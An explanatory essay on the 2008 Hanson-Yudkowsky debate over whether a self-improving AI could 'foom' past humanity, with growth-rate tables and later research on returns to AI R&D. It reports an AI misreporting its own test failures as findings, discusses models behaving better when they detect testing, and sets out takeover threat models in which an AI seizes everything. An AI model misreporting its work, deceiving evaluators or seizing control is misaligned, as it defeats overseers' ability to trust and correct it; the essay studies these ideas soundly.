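# Hanson's "Stuck In Throat" and Yudkowsky's "Disappointment in the Future" (2008)

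## The 2008 debate and Yudkowsky's view as Hanson summarised it

"Stuck In Throat" and "Disappointment in the Future" are short blog posts. The economist Robin Hanson wrote the first on 30 November 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, wrote the second a day later. Both belong to a long public argument over Yudkowsky's forecast that a single AI would at some point improve itself so fast that it left everything else in the world, including people, far behind. The debaters called such a jump, within hours or weeks, "foom", a sound effect that they used as a noun and a verb.

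Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, but he relied mostly on the study of economic growth for questions about the future. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute in California, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He worked on Friendly AI, his term for an AI whose goals are known and chosen to be good for people. The two were the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, a group blog about the systematic mistakes people make, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* entry. Scott Alexander, who was reading at the time, recalled in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that thousands of people followed the argument there. The e-book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with some of their comments,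 and the two pieces are chapters 29 and 30 of 62.

### The argument up to 30 November

Hanson opened the debate on 12 November with a parable about venture capital. A company named UberTool has found a set of tools, each of which helps to improve the others. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are far below everyone else's, then suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The next day he offered a real candidate, Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team built the mouse and a working hypertext system. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to make better tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and did not come to dominate any industry. On 15 November Hanson asked why anyone who found UberTool implausible should worry about a small team of AI minds doing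 the same thing.

(Hanson himself dates the debate from June 2008, in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, because the two had already traded posts on the subject that month. The continuous exchange starts with UberTool.)

On 18 November Hanson listed their many points of agreement. Both thought machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would probably arrive within a century. It might come from programmers writing a mind by hand, or from brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular human brain detailed enough to think as that person does. They differed modestly over these routes: Hanson thought emulation would probably come first, while Yudkowsky favoured hand-coding. They disagreed more about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and took Yudkowsky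 to put it above 10%, though Yudkowsky had not supplied that figure himself.

Hanson also asked for the argument behind the higher figure. When none came, he wrote one himself in "AI Go Foom". Hanson and Yudkowsky date that post to 10 November in the book, which must be a slip, since Hanson opens it by quoting his own post of the 18th. This first version of the argument rested entirely on growth rates. A machine can rewrite all of its own code and a brain can't, so the machine improves faster, and whatever grows faster eventually wins, perhaps within days. Yudkowsky replied with a different formulation, apologised for having rushed it, and told Hanson that he seemed to think he could predict what Yudkowsky would say next, and was wrong.

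"Stuck In Throat" is Hanson's second attempt to summarise Yudkowsky's position. He restates it in four paragraphs, accepts the last, and says what he can't accept in the others, mainly the speed Yudkowsky expects. Yudkowsky posted "Disappointment in the Future" the next day, though not as a reply. In it he copied out predictions the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made in 1999 for the decade to 2009, remarked that they weren't looking good, and warned readers against concluding that technology is naturally slow.

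In fairness to Hanson, he hadn't yet seen the main defence of the position he was objecting to. He had read several preliminary pieces, and he wrote that he was still waiting for the main argument. Yudkowsky's two long posts on why a takeoff should be fast, "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", appeared afterwards, on 1 and 2 December.

### The forecast, step by step

In Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's view, sometime in the next few decades an AI well below human level starts improving its own program, rather than being brought up to human level by its programmers. Progress is at first so slow that outsiders might not notice. Then each improvement helps the AI make more, and in less than a week it goes from much stupider than people to much smarter. Yudkowsky's own definitions, given on 1 December, are close to this. He defined "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades,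 and "foom" as an AI so far ahead that it could soon deliver technical advances that would take people decades. These would probably include molecular nanotechnology, which means making things by placing individual molecules.

Recursive self-improvement drives the jump. An AI rewrites the algorithms it thinks with, so that each gain helps produce the next. Yudkowsky's example was an AI asked to find a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is a programming task like any other, unless the AI's own memory runs on the algorithm it has just improved on. In that case, it can swap in the new one and start its next task, which may be improving another part of itself, with a better memory.

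People can't do this, and Hanson took that to be Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that an AI could outpace the society around it. Architecture here means the basic design of a mind, as opposed to what it knows. Human beings have accumulated a great deal of knowledge, including knowledge about how to think, such as the scientific method. But as Yudkowsky had pointed out in a June 2008 post, all of it still runs on a brain with the same parts as the brains of the first farmers. Discovering Bayes's theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief, did not make its discoverer reason by it, whereas an AI that found a better rule for reasoning could install it in its own mind.

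How long this takes depends on the AI's initial design. In Hanson's paraphrase, the architectures of 2008 were so bad that an AI built on them would need an eternity to foom. A much better design would have to come from the sort of hard, mathematical thinking that produced Bayes nets (diagrams of what influences what, with a probability on each link, that let a program reason about causes). In this forecast, people must first find the deep insights before the machine can carry on the work alone.

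In Hanson's summary, Yudkowsky holds that nobody could contain an AI much smarter than people, and that such an AI would take over the world if it wanted to and then achieve whatever ends it had. Yudkowsky had illustrated the reasoning with numbers in a comment on Hanson's 29 November post, "Total Tech Wars". He supposed an AI with a decisive lead and no built-in concern for people, which would get 10 units of whatever it values by trading with the rest of the world and 1,000 by taking everything. It would therefore take everything, including the atoms in human bodies. The numbers are invented, and the argument holds only if the lead is decisive, which is the point in dispute.

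On this view, the makers also could not find out beforehand what they had built, because they can learn little from an AI's behaviour while it is weak about what it will do once it is strong. Hanson stated this flatly, and Yudkowsky explained how it could happen on 11 December. An AI that rewrites itself haphazardly makes changes that help on balance, but some of them may accidentally shift its goals. Once it can rewrite itself without such accidents, it permanently keeps whatever goals it has at that point. A test run before the shift would therefore have examined different goals from the ones the AI keeps.

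It follows that if a team can't prevent everyone else from trying, its only reasonable plan is to build a Friendly AI first, one whose goals its makers know and have chosen with care.

### What Hanson was willing to grant

Hanson wrote of the plan, "I don't disagree with this last paragraph." He meant that the plan follows if the earlier steps are true. A parallel quarrel over the phrase "total war" showed how far he agreed.

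In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson had warned that a group can frame any new technology as a fight to the finish. If each side believes the other wants total victory, neither can safely cooperate, and the belief becomes self-fulfilling. He wrote that anyone who thinks AI differs from other technologies in this respect has to say why. Yudkowsky answered on 30 November in "Singletons Rule OK". A singleton, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage, is a world order with one decision-maker at the top. Yudkowsky thought some technologies might let the front-runner become a singleton, whatever anyone believed about the contest. He asked Hanson for a "line of retreat", asking what Hanson would do if AI turned out to be such a technology.

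Hanson replied that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight. Yudkowsky considered this a poor retreat. He wrote that if he came to believe a fast takeoff was impossible, he would turn to other projects, such as enhancing human intelligence. Hanson insisted that a plan to build an AI that takes over the world sounds like a declaration of war on everybody else. Yudkowsky protested that he was writing a computer program, and that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket.

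Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about substance than about vocabulary. In the same thread, part of which they kept in the book, Hanson wrote, "I might well join your coalition, given these assumptions." He added that he had tried to make this clear in "Stuck In Throat". In a comment under a post of 15 December, he approved of Yudkowsky working on such plans even if the chance of needing them was rather small, and objected only that people who overrate the chance will neglect other important futures. His one remaining practical worry was that if AIs can't in fact take over easily, projects that announce a takeover could needlessly provoke a serious conflict. That worry also depends on how likely the early steps of the scenario are.

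### Where the summary missed

Yudkowsky recognised the story as one of his but did not commit to it. At the end of "Hard Takeoff" he called it "just one entry in the bestiary, albeit a major one", and the next day he described other paths, including one in which the programmers do most of the pushing. He also wrote that he had never thought either he or Hanson started with a mostly good understanding of the other's position.

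On 11 December Yudkowsky gave up the one-week timescale, writing that his core argument did not require it and would still hold if the foom took two years. Two years is well outside the definition of "fast" he had given ten days earlier. Hanson replied that if the AI were visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard of. The slower version is much easier to believe than the one Hanson had summarised, but it requires a long period of secrecy, or at least security, which the one-week version largely does not.

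Hanson's paraphrase also makes deep insight a requirement for any successful foom. In Yudkowsky's list of 11 December, the default case is an AI built by researchers with shallow insights. It still fooms, but with goals that nobody chose, and deep insight is needed to make it Friendly. This view is darker than the one Hanson summarised, and doubting that anyone will soon find a brilliant new design is less of an answer to it. It's also a little hard to reconcile with another item on the same list, where Yudkowsky says that intelligence is mostly about architecture and architecture is mostly about deep insights.

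Yudkowsky forecast a "fast, local increase in capability". He didn't formally define "local" on 1 December, but he used it fairly clearly to mean that the jump happens in one AI or one project and the wider economy doesn't share in it. He thought the basic reason was obvious. A rapid chain of self-rewriting can't happen in human brains, because nobody will be able to modify them until the AI is already superintelligent.

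Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson had objected to "local". Yet a day earlier, in "Stuck In Throat", Hanson had named the speed as the hardest part to believe. The two descriptions are more compatible than they seem. Hanson himself expected a very fast future, since he estimated that the next great change in economic history would leave the economy doubling every week to month. But he couldn't accept that one machine would grow so much faster than everything around it that rival teams would have no time to catch up or react.

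## Why Hanson doubted that an AI could outgrow its makers in a week

Hanson's main difficulty in "Stuck In Throat" was with how fast the forecast seemed to need an AI to grow, and he gave doubling in an hour as an example. He wrote that this was far out of proportion to past growth rates, to what earlier trends would suggest, and to what most of the AI researchers he had talked to expected. His report of the researchers' views is hearsay, since he named nobody and gave no count. He had figures for the other two comparisons, because he had already spent some years estimating how fast the world economy has grown since the Stone Age.

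The growth rate mattered because it determines how much a head start matters. Suppose two projects grow equally fast, but one started a day earlier. If ability doubles every two weeks, the leader is 5% ahead. If it doubles every hour, the leader is 24 doublings ahead, or about 17 million times as capable, so an ordinary head start is enough to decide the contest.

### How unusual doubling in an hour would be

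Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) described world output since two million BC as a series of growth modes, long periods of roughly steady exponential growth. Direct figures for output go back only a century or two, so for earlier times Hanson used population estimates. He reasoned that most people lived near subsistence, so output rose roughly in step with population. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving credits him as the first to look at output, rather than population, over such a long period.

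He fitted the figures in two ways. The first adds four exponential curves, including one with a doubling time of 58 years that he found hard to interpret. The second, which he preferred, uses three curves and combines each pair, x and y, as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is large, the faster curve takes over almost at once, and when a is near zero, the change is very gradual. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry, so farming replaced foraging fairly sharply, while industry is still taking over. Because that transition is incomplete, the second fit gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, although the economy of the time was doubling about every 15.

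| Step | Four-curve fit | Hanson's preferred fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging to farming | 230,000 to 860 years: 267 times faster | 224,000 to 909 years: 246 times faster |
| Farming to industry | 860 to 15 years: 57 times faster | 909 to 6.3 years: 144 times faster |
| Industry to doubling in an hour | 15 years to 1 hour: about 131,000 times faster | 6.3 years to 1 hour: about 55,000 times faster |

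The step from 15 years to an hour is nearly 500 times larger than the largest earlier one. It also exceeds the entire acceleration from foraging to modern industry, which was about 15,000-fold.

Hanson still thought growth could become very fast. If the next transition resembles the earlier ones, his preferred fit gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, probably within a century. His estimates varied widely. In a June 1998 mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he had put the doubling time between one month and four years. In a later abstract of the growth-modes paper, he wrote of days, adding that history only "weakly suggests" this.

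Hanson's own forecast was a doubling time of two weeks, or 336 hours. Doubling in an hour would therefore take a further speed-up of a few hundred times, about the size of one more transition. This makes hourly doubling by itself less outlandish than the factor of 131,000 suggests, but Hanson couldn't accept that two such jumps would happen together inside one machine.

Hanson expected the whole economy to share in a jump in growth. Many things, such as computer hardware, grow much faster than the economy for a while, but they almost always slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one of them changes the economy so deeply that everything speeds up. In his illustration of such a change, growth picks up noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has multiplied by more than it had in the previous two million years. Even then, rivals and governments would have years to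 see the change coming. On 4 December 2008 he added that he expected worldwide jumps unless the barriers to sharing information turned out more like those that kept chimpanzees from copying human language than those around farming and industry, when people could copy a neighbour's plough or steam engine.

This pattern comes from two transitions, or three if one includes the growth of animal brains, as Hanson did. He tested it using only the data up to 1900. The four-curve fit then gave 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred fit gave only 22-fold and put the full arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020. World output has since grown roughly 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years, with no sign yet of the 6.3-year doubling time.

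Other people see no separate modes in the same history. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a commenter who had built a rival model wrote the growth rate as g = s·y^B, where y is the size of the economy and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is zero, but with any B above zero it speeds up as the economy gets larger, and the projected curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The commenter estimated B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. On this reading, there is no typical jump to compare an AI takeoff with. Hanson had tried a simple smooth curve of this sort, which reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average. His own curves missed by less than 2%, though they also had more adjustable numbers, which helps any fit. Either way, the data describe the world economy and provide little direct evidence about a single project.

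People who worry about a takeoff today mostly have slower rates in mind. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) describes years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Five years of progress in three months would be a twentyfold speed-up, smaller than either transition in Hanson's table. The comparison is loose because AI progress and world output are different quantities, but his historical objection is much weaker against this version than against doubling in an hour.

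### Hockey sticks and untested ideas

Yudkowsky had remarked that an AI's progress would look either too slow to matter or too fast to follow, because it was unlikely to fall in the narrow range where people could keep pace. In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", Hanson compared this to the sales forecasts of dot-com companies, which were flat at first and then almost vertical. He imagined a firm whose many models of demand for its product nearly all fall into two classes, slow and fast. Investors lose most of a million dollars in the slow class and make billions in the fast one, so the venture looks like a bargain even if the chance of the fast class is 0.1%. But very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, even though the models allow for it.

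Yudkowsky agreed that most AI designs would go nowhere, but pointed out that some companies do grow as large as Microsoft and Google. He also thought that much of what slows a growing company, such as bad incentives and regulation, wouldn't apply within a single mind. Hanson replied that growth does sometimes explode, but that finding a model in which it explodes is weak evidence that it will. Besides, any improver that takes the easiest gains first will find the later ones harder. Hanson's point about the burden of proof seems right, and it fits his earlier estimate of under 1%.

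Hanson had set out the rule behind this a day earlier, in "Test Near, Apply Far". New theories are easy to invent, so people should test them where evidence is plentiful before applying them to remote matters. For example, someone who explains the great voids in space by a new kind of matter should first look for that matter nearby. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before it existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. This matters because Yudkowsky thought the arrival of human intelligence was a better guide to AI than farming or industry.

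In the replies that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky also applied Hanson's rule to Hanson's own work. He argued that past data usually fit several theories. Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, might depend on the passing of time, on rising investment or on how fast researchers think, and these theories make different predictions only when computers start doing the research. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's economic model of machine intelligence left out minds that think faster than people, and he asked how many new assumptions could be added to an old model before it counted as untested. Hanson said that economists normally use one quantity of labour to cover the number of workers, their hours and their speed. That is a fair defence of the model as economics, but it doesn't show that anyone had tested the model on workers who think faster than people.

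### Cyc, and whether knowledge matters more than architecture

Hanson accepted that a better architecture could speed up growth, so he also had to doubt that people would soon find one good enough. He gave a reason in his post "I Heart Cyc". In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Lenat concluded from it that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He then started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found this plausible and noted that if architecture is overrated, a foom that depends on architecture is less likely.

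Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name inside an AI with a meaningless label and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, while Cyc would have little left except labels attached to other labels. Hanson objected that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation.

The development of large language models partly supports both men. Hanson had expected serious projects to import Cyc's hand-entered facts, but developers trained these models on text instead, so Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. However, much of the later improvement came from training broadly similar designs on more text with more computing power, which fits Lenat's view that content is the bottleneck. The label test also gives an odd result for these models, which receive each fragment of a word as an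 arbitrary number and would have learned just as well if developers had shuffled the numbers before training. Relations between labels can evidently hold a great deal of knowledge if the machine learns them itself from an enormous number of examples. Architecture still mattered, because the transformer, the 2017 design behind most of these models, made training on that scale practical.

### Does one number describe an AI's ability?

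"Stuck In Throat" ends with three shorter doubts, one of which is whether a single "smarts" parameter can summarise what very different AIs can do. Models that do well on one benchmark do tend to do well on others. The research group Epoch AI relies on this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C−D))), so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Fitting all the scores together puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

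However, the method assumes a single ability and can't by itself establish that there is one. Its estimates are also less reliable at the top of the scale, because the curve never quite reaches 100% and a perfect score would imply unlimited ability unless someone trims it. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out that the results depend on how these scores are trimmed.

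In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall index score at 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Its results vary by field. Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable scores 167. If the scales are comparable, the gap between Astra's two scores is wider than the gap between the first and third models overall. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on their benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, but they also call it bad at software engineering.

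A high place on the index doesn't guarantee good work, either. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on Epoch's tasks by the standard it sets for employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a discovery about the models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a further round of tests on Epoch's tasks, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the index.

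Hanson had good reason for his doubt, and research judgement, which an AI would need to improve itself, is among AI's weaker abilities. But uneven ability doesn't rule out a takeoff. An AI could become far better than people at AI research while remaining poor at graphic design, for example, so a single score for overall ability would be a poor warning of a takeoff.

### Could its makers slow it down and see what it wants?

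Hanson also wondered whether an AI's creators could slow its growth near human level and examine its goals. They can slow it while progress depends on training runs that people start and pay for, because they can put off the next run. But this doesn't show that they could interrupt an AI that was already rewriting itself, and in Hanson's summary the entire foom takes less than a week. A delay at one company also doesn't stop its competitors.

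Determining an AI's goals is harder. Developers test their models extensively before release, but current models often detect that they are being tested and may behave better then than at other times. More time allows more tests but doesn't remove this problem. Yudkowsky had worried that an AI's goals might change after testing, but a model that detects tests could mislead its makers even if its goals stayed the same.

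### Would brain emulations help?

The remaining doubt was whether fast brain emulations might track and manage a foom more easily. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would have about 19 years of thinking time in a week, enough to follow events that would be over before ordinary people could meet to discuss them.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map is well short of a working emulation. Hanson had thought emulation would probably arrive before hand-coded AI. Since very capable AI has come without it, emulated supervisors are unlikely to be available for a takeoff in the near future. Developers do use AI models to monitor other AI models. These monitors are fast enough, but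 someone has to check their goals too.

### Hanson's later statements

In February 2010 Hanson returned to the subject with a parody, "Is the City-ularity Near?", in which some very clever people discover a deep mathematical theory of cities. They design a city worth trillions of dollars, use the money to improve the theory, and then build a war machine and enslave everyone. Hanson wrote that nobody fears this because how well a city works depends on a great many details that no one fully understands. He thought minds were similar, with so many interdependent parts that they "best improve gradually".

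The parody gives a reason why one discovery shouldn't speed up everything at once, which Hanson's growth figures don't. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because cities are harder to experiment with than programs. An AI project can try many changes on copies of a program and keep the best, but a planner can't build a hundred versions of New York to see which works.

Hanson has continued to discuss AI risk in public. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a list of his appearances, includes an August 2023 Tech News piece entitled "AIs will be our kids, not our killers". That is a different reason for calm from the one he gave in 2008, which was based on how fast any one machine could grow.

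## Yudkowsky's answer and what AI progress since 2008 says about it

Hanson wanted arguments for the speed of the takeoff, and Yudkowsky gave them in three posts between 1 and 3 December 2008. In "Recursive Self-Improvement" he argued that a self-improving AI should follow a different growth curve from anything in economic history. "Hard Takeoff" added other reasons to expect sudden jumps. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" he listed the futures his analysis allowed and explained why he expected a single AI to pull far ahead.

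### From a bond to a self-improving AI

Yudkowsky began by describing how natural selection improved brains over hundreds of millions of years, at a steady or slightly increasing rate. Humans then accumulated knowledge roughly exponentially, because each discovery helped people make others. In both periods, whatever made the improvements stayed about the same, since natural selection didn't get better as brains did and human brains hardly changed as science advanced. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms would be different because it would improve the very thing that makes the improvements.

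He illustrated the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. The total is y = mt, where t is time and m is a constant. An owner who buys more bonds with the interest also earns interest on those. Growth is then proportional to how much the owner already has, so dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential e^(mt). If the bond cost $200, 30 years of interest would come to $300 for the owner who spends it and $664 for the one who reinvests it.

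Yudkowsky wrote, "The future contains a feedback loop that the past does not." Human knowledge was already growing roughly exponentially, so he expected the added loop to produce steeper growth. He thought it would be very odd if computing power stayed on the same curve once the computers themselves were doing the research. But he didn't believe anyone could predict a real AI's progress by solving equations for such growth.

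Feedback can also stop producing gains. A compiler, which translates programs into machine code, can optimise itself once and become perhaps 50% faster, but doing so again gains nothing. Lenat's Eurisko improved some of its own rules and then stalled. Yudkowsky compared these outcomes with a nuclear chain reaction, where k is the average number of further neutrons each neutron produces. If k is 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations, and if k is 0.9994, it halves in about the same time. He thought a self-improving AI should likewise "either flatline or FOOM". A gradual takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

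### How narrow is the keyhole?

One simple test of this claim is to vary how strongly an AI's present ability affects its further progress. Let y be its ability, starting at 1, and let dy/dt = y^a. If a is 1, doubling ability doubles the speed of progress, as with the reinvested bond. If a is below 1, doubling ability less than doubles the speed, perhaps because improvements become harder to find.

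| a | Solution | y at t = 0.9 | y at t = 10 | Each doubling compared with the one before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)^2 | 2.1 | 36 | 1.41 times as long |
| 1 | e^t | 2.5 | about 22,000 | Equally long |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 10 | No value, since y is infinite at t = 1 | Half as long |

Steady exponential growth does require a to be exactly 1, so Yudkowsky was right that it would take a coincidence. But a gradual takeoff needn't be exponential. With any a below 1, the AI keeps improving forever at a falling percentage rate. Growth is also fairly gentle when a is slightly above 1. If a is 1.1 and ability initially grows at a rate of 100% a year, it takes ten years to reach infinity. The range of values that allow a gradual takeoff is therefore quite wide, and the existence of feedback doesn't determine the value of a.

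Yudkowsky had in mind a chain of several such processes, with bottlenecks and sudden insights that the feedback would amplify. This is a good reason to expect uneven progress, but it doesn't show how large the returns are.

Yudkowsky drew his evidence on returns from evolution. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times, so he inferred that natural selection hadn't met steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to show this. Also, his earlier point about taking the easiest gains first applies to researchers but not to natural selection, which can't choose them. Yudkowsky acknowledged this possibility but considered it a small loophole.

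The equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas a real AI has to complete one round before it can use the result in the next. Ord (2026) showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if every round takes at least some fixed time, ability can't become infinite by any given date, however much each round adds, because only a finite number of rounds fit before then. Ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shorten quickly enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years, but the total for rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, grows without limit.

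Nobody expects infinite ability, and growth can still be extraordinarily fast when each round of improvement takes a fixed time. But GovAI puts the longest training runs at three months or more, so a foom within a week would need a shortcut, such as repeatedly improving one model without retraining it from scratch.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Economists describe these returns with r, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else holds it back, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. These cases correspond to a > 1 and a < 1 in the equation above.

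In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compared a new estimate with earlier ones by Erdil and colleagues (2024), Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

| Researchers | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Pace of progress compared with growth in research | None given | 1–4 |
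| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing needed to run AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise treats the evidence for explosive growth as inconclusive. The estimates are close to the boundary that Yudkowsky thought an AI was very unlikely to hit, but the ranges are so wide that the true value could be well above or below it.

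Tadepalli adds a second condition. Any research tasks that people still have to do will hold up the rest, however cheap AI labour becomes, so AI must take over those tasks quickly enough as well as becoming more efficient at the ones it already does. The central estimate for this second return is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. In 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations, which drew their inputs from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1. Tadepalli points out that the inputs are too uncertain to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

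GovAI has calculated how fast an explosion might be if AI did all the research, r stayed near Ho and Whitfill's estimates and no bottleneck appeared. The first doubling of efficiency would take 4.5 months, and each later one would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. That is too slow for Yudkowsky's original definition of "fast" but within the two years he later allowed.

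### Other sources of sudden jumps

Yudkowsky had reasons to expect a jump even without this feedback. Human and chimpanzee brains have fairly similar anatomy but very different abilities, so a few final changes to a mind's design might make it far more capable. He considered this only weak evidence, because the two lineages had millions of years to diverge.

Yudkowsky also imagined an AI that would need fifty years to make the improvements it already had in mind. It could then take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent a great many. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would become five, and each later improvement would also benefit from the extra hardware. Computers also have an advantage in serial speed, since a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while a 2008 processor ran at two billion cycles a second.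 Yudkowsky expected another jump when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard AI textbook, since it could then improve every part of its own design.

The idea of a computing windfall has held up fairly well, and the AI would no longer need to steal anything to get one. GovAI estimates that once models match experts at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers on the computing power it already has. The leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

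But Yudkowsky badly underestimated how much hardware developers would need to reach this point. He suspected that a mind roughly as capable as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. Someone may eventually write such a program, but recent progress has depended on huge computing clusters. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms produced 46% of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and that more computing power produced the rest.

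### The futures Yudkowsky allowed and ruled out

On 3 December Yudkowsky described three paths that his analysis permitted:

- Programmers with partial insight build a mind that is less intelligent than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart person, comes to understand intelligence, and fooms.
- Programmers build a mind that does many tasks well but can't usefully redesign itself, and they push it fairly smoothly up to average human ability. It already uses huge amounts of hardware, or gains little from more, so additional computers don't cause a jump.
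- Programmers with deep insight build an AI that changes itself only in ways it can prove safe. Yudkowsky saw no other way to make a Friendly AI.

He thought the smooth path less likely than the others and wrote that it would "count as a hit against me to some degree".

He also ruled out three futures. In the first, a self-improving AI climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart person and then stops. In the second, programmers push an AI to that level and somewhat beyond it, and its ability keeps rising smoothly with no explosion. In the third, which he took to be Hanson's forecast, many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy grows together as before but with a shorter doubling time.

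Language model development looks most like the smooth path, because researchers drove it and the models didn't redesign themselves. By Yudkowsky's own standard, this counts somewhat against him. Development is also getting close to a future he ruled out, since the best models now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, and sometimes outperform the experts. But they still fail at other tasks, so it is hard to say whether they have passed the level of "a very smart human". Yudkowsky wrote as though an AI would pass that level in everything at about the same time.

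Hanson's supposed forecast of narrow specialists was less accurate. Yudkowsky had argued that nobody could build an AI with humanlike ability in biology research alone, because the same mind would be able to learn many other jobs. He wrote that an economy that can make toasters should be able to make light bulbs too. The leading models are indeed general systems that can write programs, translate and discuss medicine.

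Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AIs could share improvements. Yudkowsky thought their designs would be so different that each AI would mostly keep its own gains, which was one of his main reasons for expecting a local foom. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had for many earlier technologies. He was right about methods. Designs did converge, mostly on the transformer, so a better training method can help many companies. Yudkowsky was at least partly right about learned knowledge, which is harder to transfer. Developers can train one model on another's answers or merge versions of the same model, but new models still have to relearn a great deal from scratch.

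Yudkowsky reassessed his side in September 2021, in a long written discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's early work had relied too heavily on the abstract idea of self-improvement. Yudkowsky said that deep learning, and results such as AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, had changed his views considerably. He said he had concentrated on the most interesting way for AI to advance quickly and had missed a more boring one, in which developers get powerful abilities by using far more computing power. He regretted putting so much effort into answering Hanson that he neglected the possibility that progress would be faster than he himself expected.

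Yudkowsky didn't give up the original argument, which he called "unfalsified". He still thought that a sufficiently smart AI that escapes control will foom. He also said he had always meant self-improvement as a way for an already advanced AI to go much further, not as the route to human-level generality. The 2008 posts only partly support this. Programmers do the early work in them, but in the first path he allows, the AI starts out less intelligent than its makers and improves itself to the human level and beyond. And an argument about AIs more advanced than any yet built can be unfalsified because nobody has been able to test it.

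### Speed and locality in late 2026

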